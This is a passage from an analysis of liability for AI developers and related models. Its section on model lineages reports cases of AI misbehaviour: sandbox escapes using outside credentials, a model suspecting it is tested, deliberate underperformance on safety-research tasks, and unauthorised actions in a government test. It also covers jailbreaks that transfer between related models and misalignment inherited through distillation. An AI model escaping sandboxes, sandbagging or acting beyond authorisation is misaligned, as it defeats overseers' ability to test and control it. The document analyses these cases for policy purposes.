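In DeAngelo and Gee's experiment, students under peer detection paid to check a neighbour 26% of the time, while groups under group detection funded it only once in 160 opportunities. Average contributions were 35% lower under group detection. When the researchers made detection automatic, contributions were about the same under both systems, so the gap arose because groups rarely paid for detection. Students earned only slightly less under group detection, about $14.40 a round compared with $14.90 under peer detection, because checking and punishing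 also cost money.

Much of the failure came from requiring all four students to pledge. Students pledged to group detection 34% of the time, more often than they paid to check a neighbour, but four people pledging independently at that rate would all pledge only about 1% of the time. A looser rule might not have solved the problem. In a pilot, 27% of students pledged when all four pledges were needed and only 14% when three were enough, although that difference could be due to chance.

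The students who contributed least to the project were the least willing to fund group detection, which would have exposed them. But they were about as willing as generous students to pay for a check on a neighbour.

AI developers that shared a liability might have the same difficulty agreeing on a common inspector, because the developer with the most to hide could refuse. B could test A's released model on drug combinations without anyone's agreement, and D could run its own checks on B's assistant. Checks between trading partners are therefore easier to start than a joint scheme, but a firm still has to find them worth the cost. Students in the laboratory usually declined to check, even though a check cost only $1.

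Sharing gains may also encourage reporting. *Cooperation through collective punishment and participation* mentions a production experiment by Jeffrey Carpenter and colleagues in which profit sharing led participants to report others who shirked, and effort rose. A developer that takes a share of its customers' revenue might have a similar reason to report problems in their products, at least if it expects those problems to become known anyway.

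### Borrowers who guarantee one another

Joint-liability loans, like those of the Grameen Bank, allow the question to be studied outside the laboratory. They encourage borrowers to police one another, but they may also put too much pressure on people and discourage reliable clients from borrowing at all.

In *Group versus Individual Liability*, Giné and Karlan (2014) tested group liability in two randomised trials with borrowers from the Green Bank of Caraga in the Philippines. One trial removed group liability from existing groups of borrowers. The other randomly assigned villages to group or individual liability from the start. *Group Versus Individual Liability in the Philippines*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in such trials, reports a sample of 237 lending centres on the island of Leyte.

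If borrowers had repaid mainly because of the shared guarantee, defaults should have risen without it. Giné and Karlan found no increase in the short or long run. After three years, the existing groups that had switched to individual liability were larger. J-PAL reports that individual liability was much better at attracting new clients and made existing centres 13.7 percentage points (37%) less likely to dissolve. These figures imply a dissolution rate of roughly 23% instead of 37%.

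One advantage of joint liability was that bank officers preferred it. In new areas, they were less willing to open groups in villages with individual liability, even though defaults had not risen, and this slowed the programme's growth. Their caution also makes the default results in new areas harder to interpret. If officers opened individual-liability groups only where they trusted the borrowers, that selection could have kept defaults low.

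In both trials, borrowers who no longer guaranteed their neighbours' loans still saw them at weekly group meetings, and may have repaid partly to protect their reputations. Borrowers in the first trial had also joined under group liability, which may already have kept out the riskiest people. The trials show that the guarantee added little among people who already knew and regularly met one another. It might add more among strangers, but they would also find it harder to police one another.

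Business customers, like these borrowers, choose whom to deal with. But a missed loan payment shows up within days, and everyone knows who missed it. A flaw in a prescription assistant may stay hidden for months, and A and B may then dispute which of them caused it. D also has no weekly meeting where it can pressure B.

The effect on new clients may apply to AI more easily. Careful borrowers could avoid joint liability by not borrowing, and hospitals might similarly avoid small AI firms because of the AI LEAD Act's stand-in rule. A regulator that counted only failures among hospitals still using small firms' products would overlook the patients who lost a useful tool.

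### What happened when American parents gained protection

The strongest evidence on corporate parents comes from a dispute over a chemical works in Muskegon, Michigan. CPC International, which later became Bestfoods, set up a subsidiary to buy the works in 1965. A new owner took over in 1972 and went bankrupt five years later. State inspectors found thousands of leaking and even exploding drums of waste, and the cleanup would cost tens of millions of dollars.

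Under the federal Superfund law of 1980, the "owner or operator" of a toxic site must pay to clean it up, even after the site has closed. American appeals courts disagreed about when a parent company was the operator of its subsidiary's plant. In three regional circuits, a parent was liable if it could control the subsidiary's activities. In four others, it was liable only if it had actually controlled them, for example by taking part in day-to-day operations. In the remaining four, it was liable only if a court could pierce the corporate veil.

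In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected both broader tests. According to FindLaw's *Supreme Court Issues Major Decision Limiting Liability of Corporate Parents Under CERCLA*, the ruling makes a parent liable for cleanup costs only if a court can pierce the veil or the parent itself ran the operations that led to the pollution. A parent can appoint the subsidiary's directors, approve its budget and monitor its performance without becoming liable.

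The ruling gave parents new protection for plants in seven circuits and changed much less in the other four. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) uses this difference as a natural experiment, comparing changes in pollution at plants in the two groups of circuits while controlling for each plant's parent company and the chemicals the plant used. The data cover 6,953 parent companies, averaging 2.8 plants each, from 1994 to 2003. In the five years after the ruling, toxic emissions into the ground rose 5–9% at subsidiaries whose parents had gained protection, relative to the others.

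Pollution rose because the plants did less to prevent it, not because they produced more. Akey and Appel report in their 2020 working-paper version that plants became 15–17% less likely to cut pollution by improving their production processes, for instance by modifying equipment. Subsidiaries of publicly traded parents became about a third less likely to do so. Output, employment and the use of simpler measures, such as better record-keeping and maintenance schedules, did not change measurably.

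Parents respond to this kind of liability mainly when the subsidiary cannot pay for cleanup. A solvent subsidiary already bears that cost, so making the parent liable adds little. Akey and Appel divided the plants by how promptly they had paid their suppliers before the ruling. Emissions rose and pollution control fell among the slower payers, while emissions did not rise among the faster payers. This fits Shavell's judgment-proof problem, but the two groups also differed in other ways, so the comparison is less secure than the main result. The ruling may also have weakened subsidiaries financially, as the share with high-risk credit scores rose by about one percentage point from roughly 4%.

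Akey and Appel found no increase in pollution among plants without a parent company. Those plants should also have polluted more if something else had changed in the seven circuits around 1998, such as the local economy or public attitudes to pollution. Their main result also held when they left out any one circuit. The companies report their own emissions, although the Environmental Protection Agency audits the figures and can penalize false reports.

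The ruling took liability away from parents, so its effect may not reverse if a legislature imposes new liability. Parents might not install the equipment that others had stopped installing, and some might sell the subsidiary instead. The estimate also comes from an industry where regulators already controlled waste at working plants under a separate law. Parent liability may matter more for a product with less supervision, but these data cannot show how much more.

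P is in much the same position as these parents. It can approve B's testing budget, replace B's managers and refuse to release the assistant, so it can act on a threat of liability. This study is therefore the best evidence here that making P liable would lead to more testing. It does not support holding S or D liable, because neither has a say in B's budget.

The study also bears on how closely a parent should have to be involved before it is liable. The ARCH Act requires day-to-day managerial authority, which is close to the test of actual control that four circuits used before 1998. Emissions rose by similar amounts whether the ruling removed that test or the broader test of ability to control, so the estimates don't show that the broader test had deterred more.

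## Whether models in one lineage share a fault

One AI model cannot restrain another the way a parent company can restrain its subsidiary. The reason to act against models related to a failed one is that they may share its defect, and how likely that is depends on how they are related. Suppose that Company R, a rival of B, also fine-tuned its prescription checker from A's base model.

### How a fault passes from one model to another

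The most direct way for a fault to pass from one model to another is through the weights. Fine-tuning only adjusts the existing weights, so much of what the base model learned survives, including its weaknesses. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) studied this with jailbreaks, which are inputs that get around a model's safeguards. Jailbreaks developed on a base model worked much better on models fine-tuned from it than jailbreaks developed on unrelated models did. The paper also presents a defence that reduced the problem without making the models less useful, though it was designed for one type of attack. A firm like R may therefore be able to repair some inherited weaknesses itself.

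Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, point out that fine-tuning passes a weakness from a parent model to its child but not from child to parent. If the drug error was already in A's base model, every product built on that model is suspect. If B's fine-tuning introduced the error, only products built on B's version are suspect, which excludes R's.

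It can be hard to tell where an error began. In *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) compare a fine-tuned model to a blended soup, because the ingredients' contributions are hard to separate. They also warn that a firm may be unable to reverse a choice made earlier in the chain. In one of their case studies, when base models met a fairness standard, the models fine-tuned from them had a different trade-off between fairness and performance, even when the later developer used another standard.

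Models can also share a fault because they share training data. If A and an unrelated developer, Company E, trained models on the same faulty table of drug interactions, both models might miss the same combination. A search confined to A's lineage would not find the error in E's product.

Distillation can copy mistakes that are visible in the training data. A student model trained on a teacher model's answers about prescriptions will learn the wrong answers along with the right ones. But distillation can also pass on traits that have no visible connection to the training data, an effect known as subliminal learning. In the usual experiment, described in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), researchers give a teacher a trait, such as a love of cats, and train a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. When they then ask the student about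 cats, it often favours cats too. According to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), a student that shares its teacher's base model can even inherit misalignment (a tendency to act against its developers' intentions) after researchers have filtered every visible trace of it from the data.

### How much ancestry matters

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) measured how far this effect depends on ancestry. The researchers trained small teacher models to prefer a particular animal and had them produce sequences of numbers. They then filtered the sequences and trained student models on them. They trained control students on numbers from models without the preference. A run counted as a transfer if the student gave the animal's name a higher probability than any control did. Every row below uses only Pythia, a family of small open models,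 except the last, which pairs Pythia with another family, OLMo.

| Teacher and student | Runs with a transfer | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

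Transfers would rarely have occurred in more than 5% of runs by chance, so some unrelated students picked up the preference. The effect was usually tiny, but it reached 61 points in one run with different starting weights and data order. Ancestry mattered less within the OLMo family, where transfers occurred in 86% of runs with the same model and 37% of runs in which both the starting weights and the training data differed.

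These results conflict in part with *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), which treats a shared model as a requirement and found the effect only with low-rank training, a low-compute method that adjusts a small add-on to the weights. Tang and colleagues produced the effect without that method, and also when the student wrote the training text itself and the teacher only supplied probabilities for each next word. A few hundred texts produced about 90% of the effect that 20,000 did. A developer therefore cannot rule out an inherited trait just by checking the text.

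Most of these models were far smaller than commercial ones, and the traits were harmless preferences. A missed drug combination is a gap in knowledge, and the experiments did not test whether such gaps pass between models in the same hidden way. But the results suggest that fine-tuning from a faulty model is a much stronger reason for suspicion than distillation from one with a different base. The ARCH Act's "chain of development" includes both, so a court would have to account for the difference when dividing the loss.

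### Relatives that behave differently

Models from one developer can differ sharply. Anthropic tested several of its Claude models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a model from other systems. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.2 in 3.1% and Opus 5.5 in 3.3%. A regulator that grouped these models by name would have put Mythos 5.2 with Mythos 5, although its result on this test was much closer to that of Opus 5.5.

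*Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) also reports the improvement. But Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to say it suspected it was being tested, so it may behave worse in ordinary use than the 3.1% figure implies.

A newer model can also have a problem that an earlier one lacked. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in coding tasks presented as safety research, and about 16% in matching tasks presented as research on making models more capable. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. If a regulator had restricted both models because of Astra's results, Sol's users would have lost access to a model that didn't have the fault.

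A model's name is not a reliable sign of its ancestry. Neither "Mythos 5.2" nor "GPT-6" shows whether the developer started from an earlier model's weights or trained new ones. One model can also have several names. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are "the same underlying model", but that Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version says that the same model also powers a third product, Claude Security.

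One product can also contain several models. Pogorelec reports that when Fable 5.2's safeguards block a request, Opus 4.8 answers it if it is about cybersecurity and Opus 5 answers it if it is about biology. An investigator therefore has to establish which model produced a harmful answer before looking for related models, and whether the fault is in the weights or the safeguards. A fault in the weights of version 5.2 would affect both Fable and Mythos, whereas a hole in Fable's safeguards might not matter for Mythos, which has looser safeguards by design.

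### How investigators infer a lineage

Developers who share a model on the website Hugging Face don't have to state which model it came from, and nobody verifies the answer if they do. Ogawa and colleagues tried to work out the ancestry without seeing the weights. Their method relies on the fact that a model fine-tuned on a task assigns higher probabilities to the correct answers in its training examples, and that models derived from it usually keep much of that gain.

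For each task, the method compares the average log-probability that two models, *f* and *m*, give to the correct answers. Let *δ*₁ be the largest gain of *m* over *f* on any task, *δ*₂ the second-largest gain, and *δ*min the lowest value, which is negative if *m* does worse than *f* on some task. The score for *f* being the parent of *m* is

*s* = *δ*₁ − max(*δ*₂, |*δ*min|).

A model should differ from its real parent only on the task it was fine-tuned for. Suppose R fine-tuned A's base model to check prescriptions, and then Q fine-tuned R's model to write discharge letters. Q's model is 0.8 better than R's on letters and no better on prescriptions, so R's model gets a score of 0.8 as the parent. Q's model is 0.8 better than A's base model on letters and 0.6 better on prescriptions, so A's model gets a score of only 0.2. Q's model would score −0.8 as the parent of R's, because R's model is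 worse at letters. The method calculates a score for every pair and picks the family tree with the highest total.

Ogawa and colleagues tested the method on 25 families of seven or nine models each. It found the right parent for 74% of the models when given the actual training examples, and for 56% when given similar examples that the models had not seen. Guessing that every model came directly from the original base model would have been right 32% of the time. In families built on a larger base model, the method was right only 23% of the time with unseen examples, worse than guessing. A variant did better with the training examples (84%) but worse on average with unseen ones (50%).

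Even these results depend on favourable conditions. The researchers gave the method the original base model, a complete list of the tasks, and every model in the family. When the method had to guess the base model as well, its accuracy on unseen examples fell to 48%. The method also cannot handle a model made by merging two others.

A regulator with the power to demand weights would have much better evidence than one that could only query the models. In the same families, a simple comparison of weights found every link between parent and child, though not which of the two came first. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) proposes testing lineage another way, by checking whether the knowledge a model inherited and the knowledge it discarded together match its supposed parent's knowledge. It also warns that some firms make false claims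 about where a model came from.

The scoring method poses a more serious problem for a developer outside the family, because it assigns a parent to every model except the original base. If an investigator included E's unrelated model by mistake, the method would place it somewhere in A's lineage. Investigators need a separate test of whether two models are related before they use the method.

Even an accurate test of that kind would produce many false matches if few of the models it screened were related. Suppose 50 of the 1,050 medical assistants on the market descend from A's base model. A test that finds 90% of the descendants and wrongly matches 5% of the others would flag 45 descendants and 50 unrelated products. If a ban costs each developer and its customers $300,000 a week, banning all 95 for ten weeks would cost E and its customers $3 million, and the developers and customers of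 all 50 unrelated products $150 million. Testing all 95 for the drug error at $100,000 each would cost $9.5 million. In a lawsuit, a false match could also expose E to a claim for the patients' whole loss, and E would have to pay lawyers to disprove the match.

### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators have grounded aircraft that had not yet failed. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases, faulty data from a single sensor led flight-control software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did so two days later. The FAA lifted its order in November 2020, after Boeing had changed the software to compare two sensors and limited how often it could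 activate. Airlines had to modify each aircraft and retrain their pilots before flying it again.

The grounding of the 737 MAX stopped hundreds of aircraft that had never crashed and cost airlines that had done nothing wrong a lot of money, but it did not hold those airlines responsible for the crashes. Every MAX had the same faulty software, MCAS. Older 737s, which shared the name and much of the design but did not have MCAS, kept flying.

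Boeing's punishment was separate from the grounding. In January 2021 it agreed with the US Justice Department to pay a criminal penalty of $243.6 million for misleading the FAA about MCAS, along with $1.77 billion in compensation for airlines. Repairing the aircraft did not cancel the penalty, which was for past conduct, but it did remove the reason for the grounding, which was to prevent another crash. If the FAA had grounded the repaired aircraft for another year to punish Boeing, it would have punished airlines and passengers too.

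The same distinction applies to recalling an AI model. A recall should depend on what the model does now and end when the fault is fixed, whereas punishment should depend on what the developer did. A developer can deserve punishment for a fault it has already fixed, and a careful developer may have to recall a model because of a fault nobody could have foreseen.

The US government came close to grounding an AI model in June 2026. It had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. On 12 June it imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). CyberScoop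 reported that the company restored access on 1 July with new safeguards against the bypass.

This was legally an export control, not a recall, but it resembled the grounding in some ways. It applied to two named models, not to everything called Claude, and it ended after Anthropic had added safeguards. It is less clear that its scope matched the fault, because the reported problem was in Fable's safeguards, but the controls also covered Mythos, which has the same weights and looser safeguards. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the outcome as a "fragile truce" between the company and the administration. Outsiders can tell a safety measure from a bargaining tactic if the regulator publishes the fault it is worried about and the test for its repair.

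### Testing relatives for the specific fault

The MAX fleet is a good analogy for copies of a single model. If B's assistant has the drug error, every hospital's copy of the same version has it too, and a regulator can stop them all based on one test. R's product may not have the error, either because fine-tuning removed it or because it came from B's own work and was never in R's product. A regulator should therefore test each related model for the specific fault, restrict those that have it until their developers repair them, and release the rest.

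R may be able to restrict its product instead of withdrawing it. If the product misses only one drug combination, R could send every prescription that contains those drugs to a pharmacist, and hospitals could keep using the product for everything else. If the error comes from the base model and R cannot correct it, R may have to switch to another base model or wait for A to repair this one.

The regulator also has to decide how many times to run the test, because a faulty model may fail only occasionally. If a model fails in a proportion *r* of independent runs, the chance that it passes *n* runs in a row is

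(1 − *r*)^*n*.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a British government test in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. A model with that failure rate would pass a single run 79% of the time and ten runs in a row about 10% of the time. If the failure rate were 3.1%, a regulator would need about 95 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Passing never proves that a model is free of the fault, so the regulator has to set an acceptable failure rate in advance and choose the number of runs to match.

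Testing takes time, and patients could suffer harm while it goes on. Let *f* now be the chance that a relative has the fault, *H* the harm it would cause each week if it does, and *V* the weekly cost of stopping it. Stopping the product during the test is worthwhile if

*fH* > *V*.

Suppose *H* is $1 million and *V* is $300,000, so a regulator should stop a product if the chance of a fault is above 30%. If 60% of the products built on A's base model have the error, the regulator should stop those whose developers confirm that they used that model. But suppose the only evidence is the test that flagged 95 products, of which 45 are true descendants. Then 27 of the 95 are likely to have the error (60% of 45), assuming that the unrelated products do not. The chance for each flagged product is 28%, so the regulator should leave them on the market while it tests them. For the MAX, the chance of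 a shared fault was close to 100% and the possible harm was hundreds of deaths, so there was a strong case for stopping the whole fleet at once.

Testing for one fault can miss others. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports experiments in which a teacher's trait sometimes strengthened a different trait in the student, and this effect could be larger than the transfer of the original trait. A model distilled from B's might therefore pass the drug test and still have another fault. That is a reason to test distilled models more widely, but not to restrict one before a test finds a fault, unless the risk is high enough to justify a pause.

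R would lose sales during a restriction even if it had been careful. When the error came from A's base model, R should be able to recover those losses from A, much as the airlines received compensation from Boeing. If a regulator relied on a false match to take E's product off the market, E has no such claim against A, so the regulator should pay.

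## How liable groups restructure to escape

When a rule makes a parent company pay for its subsidiary's failures, the parent can save money by making the subsidiary safer or by ceasing to be its parent. Companies in the chemical and oil industries have done both.

### When it pays to let the subsidiary go

In the earlier example, a subsidiary's AI system could cause $100 million of harm, with a probability of 5% without testing and 1% with it. Testing costs $2 million and leaves $1 million of expected harm, so a parent liable for the whole loss has an expected total cost of $3 million if it orders the tests.

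Suppose the parent instead transfers the subsidiary, with its $20 million in assets, to owners outside the group. The new owners can lose only those assets, so they skip the tests. Their expected payment is 5% of $20 million, or $1 million, which a buyer would deduct from the price. The parent therefore gains if the separation costs less than $2 million in fees and disruption. The probability of harm stays at 5%, the same as if the parent had never been liable, and the separation adds its own cost.

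More generally, let *m* be the cost of care, *L* the loss, *A* the subsidiary's assets and *s* the cost of separation. As before, *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the probabilities of harm without and with care. Separation is cheaper for the parent than care if

*s* < *m* + *q*₁*L* − *q*₀*A*.

If the possible loss doubled to $200 million, the right-hand side would rise from $2 million to $3 million. Heavier liability therefore makes separation more attractive, provided it ends the parent's liability completely.

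It also matters who the new owners are. If another corporate group bought the subsidiary, that group would become the liable parent and would order the tests itself. The parent therefore has to transfer the subsidiary to owners whom the law does not reach, such as ordinary shareholders. It can do this through a spin-off, in which it gives its own shareholders the shares in the subsidiary, which then becomes an independent company.

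### Small firms in hazardous industries

Separation is especially tempting when harm takes years to appear. A worker exposed to a carcinogen may fall ill only after the firm that did the dangerous work has closed. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, argued that this gave large American firms a reason to hand hazardous stages of production to small ones. They used regressions to study the rate at which small firms entered the economy between 1967 and 1980, and linked faster entry in risky sectors to changes in liability rules in the early 1970s. Brooks (2002), in *Liability and Organizational Choice*, quotes their estimate that the incentive to evade liability had increased the number of small corporations in the United States by roughly 20%.

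That is a very large effect for one motive to have on a whole economy. The regressions also measured the entry of small firms, not whether large firms handed work over to them. When the study reappeared as a book chapter, Ringleb and Wiggins (2002) concluded only that divestiture "may be a significant problem".

*Taxation, Fines, and Producer Liability Rules* (Hamilton, 1998) showed that small firms can enter after liability rises even if nobody is trying to escape it. In its example, an accident at a firm with output *y* causes damage of *b* + *βy*², so that damage grows faster than output, and the most economical output for each firm is √(*b*/*β*). If a change in the law quadruples *β*, each firm halves its output. Unless customers also buy half as much, new firms enter to supply the rest. Every firm in this example can pay for all the harm it causes, and each takes more care than before.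 The entry of small firms is therefore weak evidence of evasion unless there is also evidence that they cannot pay.

In *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, Alberini and Austin (1999) studied chemical spills. Between 1987 and 1995, the number of American states whose own clean-up laws imposed strict liability rose from 27 to 40. States with serious spills were more likely to adopt it, so simpler comparisons hid its benefits. After allowing for this, they found that strict liability made spills less severe. They also found a pattern consistent with firms moving riskier work to small companies that were partly sheltered from liability, and thought the practice was widespread. They had only state totals, so they could not observe individual firms doing this, but the results suggest that liability can improve safety even while some firms evade it.

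In one clear case, Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone in 1973 to Life Sciences Products, a small company run by two of its former employees. Life Sciences bought its raw materials from Allied and sold the Kepone back to it. Dust covered the plant's floor, and emissions sometimes stopped traffic nearby. The Environmental Protection Agency fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but the company was worth $32 at the time and never paid.

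### Why oil companies kept shipping their own oil

After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska in 1989, Congress increased liability for spills and let states impose their own rules. Twenty states put no limit on what a company could owe. Industry groups predicted that the major oil companies would leave shipping to small operators with old tankers and few assets, but Brooks found that the majors did the opposite.

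This is because a company may still have to pay for a contractor's accident. In the AI example, suppose that after separation there is a chance *v* that a court makes the former parent pay the $80 million the subsidiary cannot cover. The parent's expected payment then rises by 5% of $80 million times *v*, or $4 million × *v*. If separation costs $0.5 million, it is worthwhile only if *v* is below 37.5%. The former parent would also lose its power to order tests, which would make the accident five times as likely.

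Heavier liability can then discourage separation. If the possible loss doubles to $200 million, the parent will separate only if *v* is below about 28%. In Brooks's numerical example, the cut-off similarly falls from 70% to 57% when the damage doubles. He concludes that heavier liability reduces contracting out whenever there is any chance of having to pay for the contractor. His example doesn't support that for small chances, because the cut-off never falls below 50%, however large the damage, so a company with a 25% chance of having to pay would still contract the work out.

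Through the 1980s, about 20 major oil companies and their affiliates carried 27–29% of the crude oil that moved by water within the United States. Their share rose from 29% in 1989 to 62% in 1990 and stayed above 60%. The majors' domestic tanker shipments rose by 114% in the United States in 1990. In Britain, where liability rules did not change, they rose by 12% that year and fell back the next. Independent operators had not forced the majors to carry more oil themselves, since they mostly stayed in the American market without a lasting increase in their rates.

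This is good evidence that the predicted shift to small carriers did not happen, but it is less clear how much of the increase came from the new liability. The majors' share of American tanker capacity hardly changed until 1993, so at first they must have carried the extra oil by using their own ships more or operating other owners' ships. A doubling within a year also seems very fast for a response to a law passed that year.

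Many of the oil majors responded to the new liability by moving their American shipping into separate subsidiaries, often with names unrelated to the parent's. Exxon Shipping became SeaRiver, though Exxon denied that it was trying to avoid liability, and Texaco took its name off 31 tankers. Others, including Ashland and Marathon, sold shipping businesses. Brooks's figures count a subsidiary's cargo as the parent's, so they show that the majors kept control of the shipping, but not that they kept all their assets at risk.

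### The Tronox spin-off

The oil company Kerr-McGee struggled to find a merger partner in the 1990s because buyers did not want its old environmental liabilities. *Environmental Spinoffs* (Larcker, Tayan and Baker) describes how Kerr-McGee separated those liabilities from its oil business. It moved assets out of its chemicals business and assigned liabilities, including some from chemical operations it had already closed, to the companies that would become Tronox. It then spun off Tronox in two stages in 2005 and 2006. Three months later, the oil company Anadarko agreed to buy Kerr-McGee for $16 billion.

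Tronox's listing documents reported reserves of $239 million for environmental liabilities, and Kerr-McGee promised to reimburse at most $100 million beyond those reserves. But when Kerr-McGee tried to sell Tronox earlier, one group of investors offered $1.2 billion for it without the environmental liabilities and only $300 million with them. Tronox went bankrupt in 2009 and sued.

A judge found that Kerr-McGee had acted with "intent to hinder" its creditors. Anadarko, which had bought the company supposedly free of the old liabilities, ultimately paid $5.15 billion. The transfer therefore failed as an escape from liability, but only about eight years after the spin-off. The evidence of motive was also unusually good, since Kerr-McGee had considered ways of shedding the liabilities as early as 1998.

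Other spun-off companies have had less success against their former parents. Chemours sued DuPont in 2019, claiming that it had received two-thirds of DuPont's environmental liabilities but only 19% of its business lines. A judge sent the dispute to arbitration, as the companies' separation agreement required.

### Owning just under half

A law can also define an affiliate by how much of it someone owns. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) freezes the property of people on its sanctions lists, and Americans generally may not do business with them. Under OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014), the same restrictions apply to any company at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by sanctioned people, even if the company itself is not on a list. OFAC adds their stakes together, so the rule covers a company in which one sanctioned person owns 30%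 and another owns 20%.

A bank can apply this rule simply by adding up shares, but a small sale can free a whole company from sanctions. If the owner with 20% sells one percentage point to an employee, the total falls to 49% and the company can trade again, although the same people may still run it. OFAC can add such a company to its list separately, and it warns Americans to be careful with companies that a sanctioned person may control without owning half.

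Owners have responded to the 50% threshold. In *Divestments of Companies Owned by Sanctioned Russian Billionaire*, the research firm Kharon found that Viktor Vekselberg's stakes in several companies had fallen below 50%, and that past and current managers of his Renova Group had taken over shares in multiple cases. Financial Advisor's *Russian Billionaires Reshape Their Fortunes While They Can* calls selling shares to get under the threshold "a popular maneuver". When Alfa-Bank announced in March 2022 that two sanctioned shareholders had left, it said that each of the remaining five held less than a controlling stake, according to Fojcik (2022). That would not be enough to avoid sanctions under OFAC's rule if several of the five were sanctioned, because their stakes would be added together.

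Selling a stake is evasion only if the seller keeps the control that the law was meant to remove. Some reductions in ownership achieve the purpose of the sanctions. JD Supra's *OFAC Relaxes Russia Sanctions* explains that OFAC removed three of Oleg Deripaska's companies from its list after they agreed to cut his stake below 50%, change their boards, and submit to audits and reporting requirements.

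These cases do not show how common the practice is. A direct test would be to count the companies in which a sanctioned person held between 45% and 50%, before and after the sanctions. *Russian Evasion of EU Targeted Sanctions* (2024) describes a project that tracks ownership changes at European firms under sanctioned Russian control. The project's data could support such a count.

The evidence on relocation is better. *Why Sanctions Failed to Restrain Russia's Oligarchs* (Gelfand, 2026) summarises a study of 71 companies that Russian oligarchs controlled and about 1,800 affiliated entities. The share of oligarch-affiliated companies in tax havens rose from 5% in 2009 to 30% in 2023. Among sanctioned firms, those operating in EU countries that required companies to disclose their real owners increased their tax-haven subsidiaries by 55–200% relative to firms not subject to such rules. This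 suggests that disclosure rules in some countries encouraged companies to move to others.

OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (March 2026) lists warning signs that a sale exists only on paper, such as a price well below market value, a buyer who is a relative or close associate, a sale close to the date of the sanctions, and a seller who stays involved. Vladimir Potanin, for example, transferred a Cypriot company to four foundations, each benefiting one of his young children. OFAC concluded that he still had an interest in the foundations and blocked their payments.

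The law firm Davis Polk objects that weighing all these circumstances is hard to reconcile with a rule based only on ownership, which OFAC had chosen because it was clear. A bank that has added up the shares correctly may still be penalized for misjudging who was in charge. But if the rule is only a fixed threshold, an owner can sell just enough shares to fall below it.

### What AI companies might do

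An AI group could train its models in a subsidiary that has little money. Oil companies have used separate subsidiaries, and shipowners have put individual high-risk ships into separate companies, but it is still a prediction that AI groups will do this to escape liability for a model. The subsidiary would need a lot of money to train a leading model, but it could have none left by the time the model causes harm. Customers wary of the AI LEAD Act's stand-in rule might also limit the practice by avoiding such a subsidiary.

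A parent could also keep its subsidiary but stop managing it. Under the ARCH Act's test of day-to-day managerial authority, the parent in the example would then face only $1 million in expected losses (5% of its $20 million investment), compared with a cost of $3 million if it stayed liable and ordered the tests. It would also avoid the cost of a sale, so it would gain unless giving up daily control cost it more than $2 million, which could easily happen with a valuable AI product.

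This too is a prediction for AI. Akey and Appel found that pollution rose after American parents gained protection, which shows that parents respond to such rules, but not that they withdrew from management to qualify. Courts have sometimes given companies a reason to stay away, however. Brooks describes a case in which the main evidence that Standard Oil controlled a contractor was that it had given the contractor safety manuals. Lawyers may advise a company against sending a manual if doing so can make it liable.

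Developers may leave a base model out of their documentation if declaring it could lead to a lawsuit or a recall. False claims about ancestry already occur, but their use to escape liability for a related model is a prediction. Suppose Company R expects to lose $3 million during a pause if it admits that its prescription checker descends from A's base model, and investigators would discover a false declaration 60% of the time. Hiding the connection would save R $1.2 million on average. An extra fine of more than $2 million for a false declaration would remove that gain. A regulator could also reduce the losses from an honest declaration by testing declared models first and releasing the sound ones quickly.

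Relocation has some precedent in the AI industry, although the documented case involves trade restrictions on a chip maker. The United States put the Chinese company Shanghai Biren Technology and several named affiliates on an export-control list. Kharon found two subsidiaries that the listing did not cover because they were formed later. The Commerce Department's Affiliates Rule was meant to close this kind of gap.

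An AI developer that moved abroad to avoid liability would gain less if the law applied wherever it sold its model. Some tanker companies said they would boycott American ports after 1990, but most kept coming because the United States was the world's largest market. Moving could still make it harder for victims to collect, particularly if the developer had no property in the country where it sold the model.

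### Requiring enough assets or insurance

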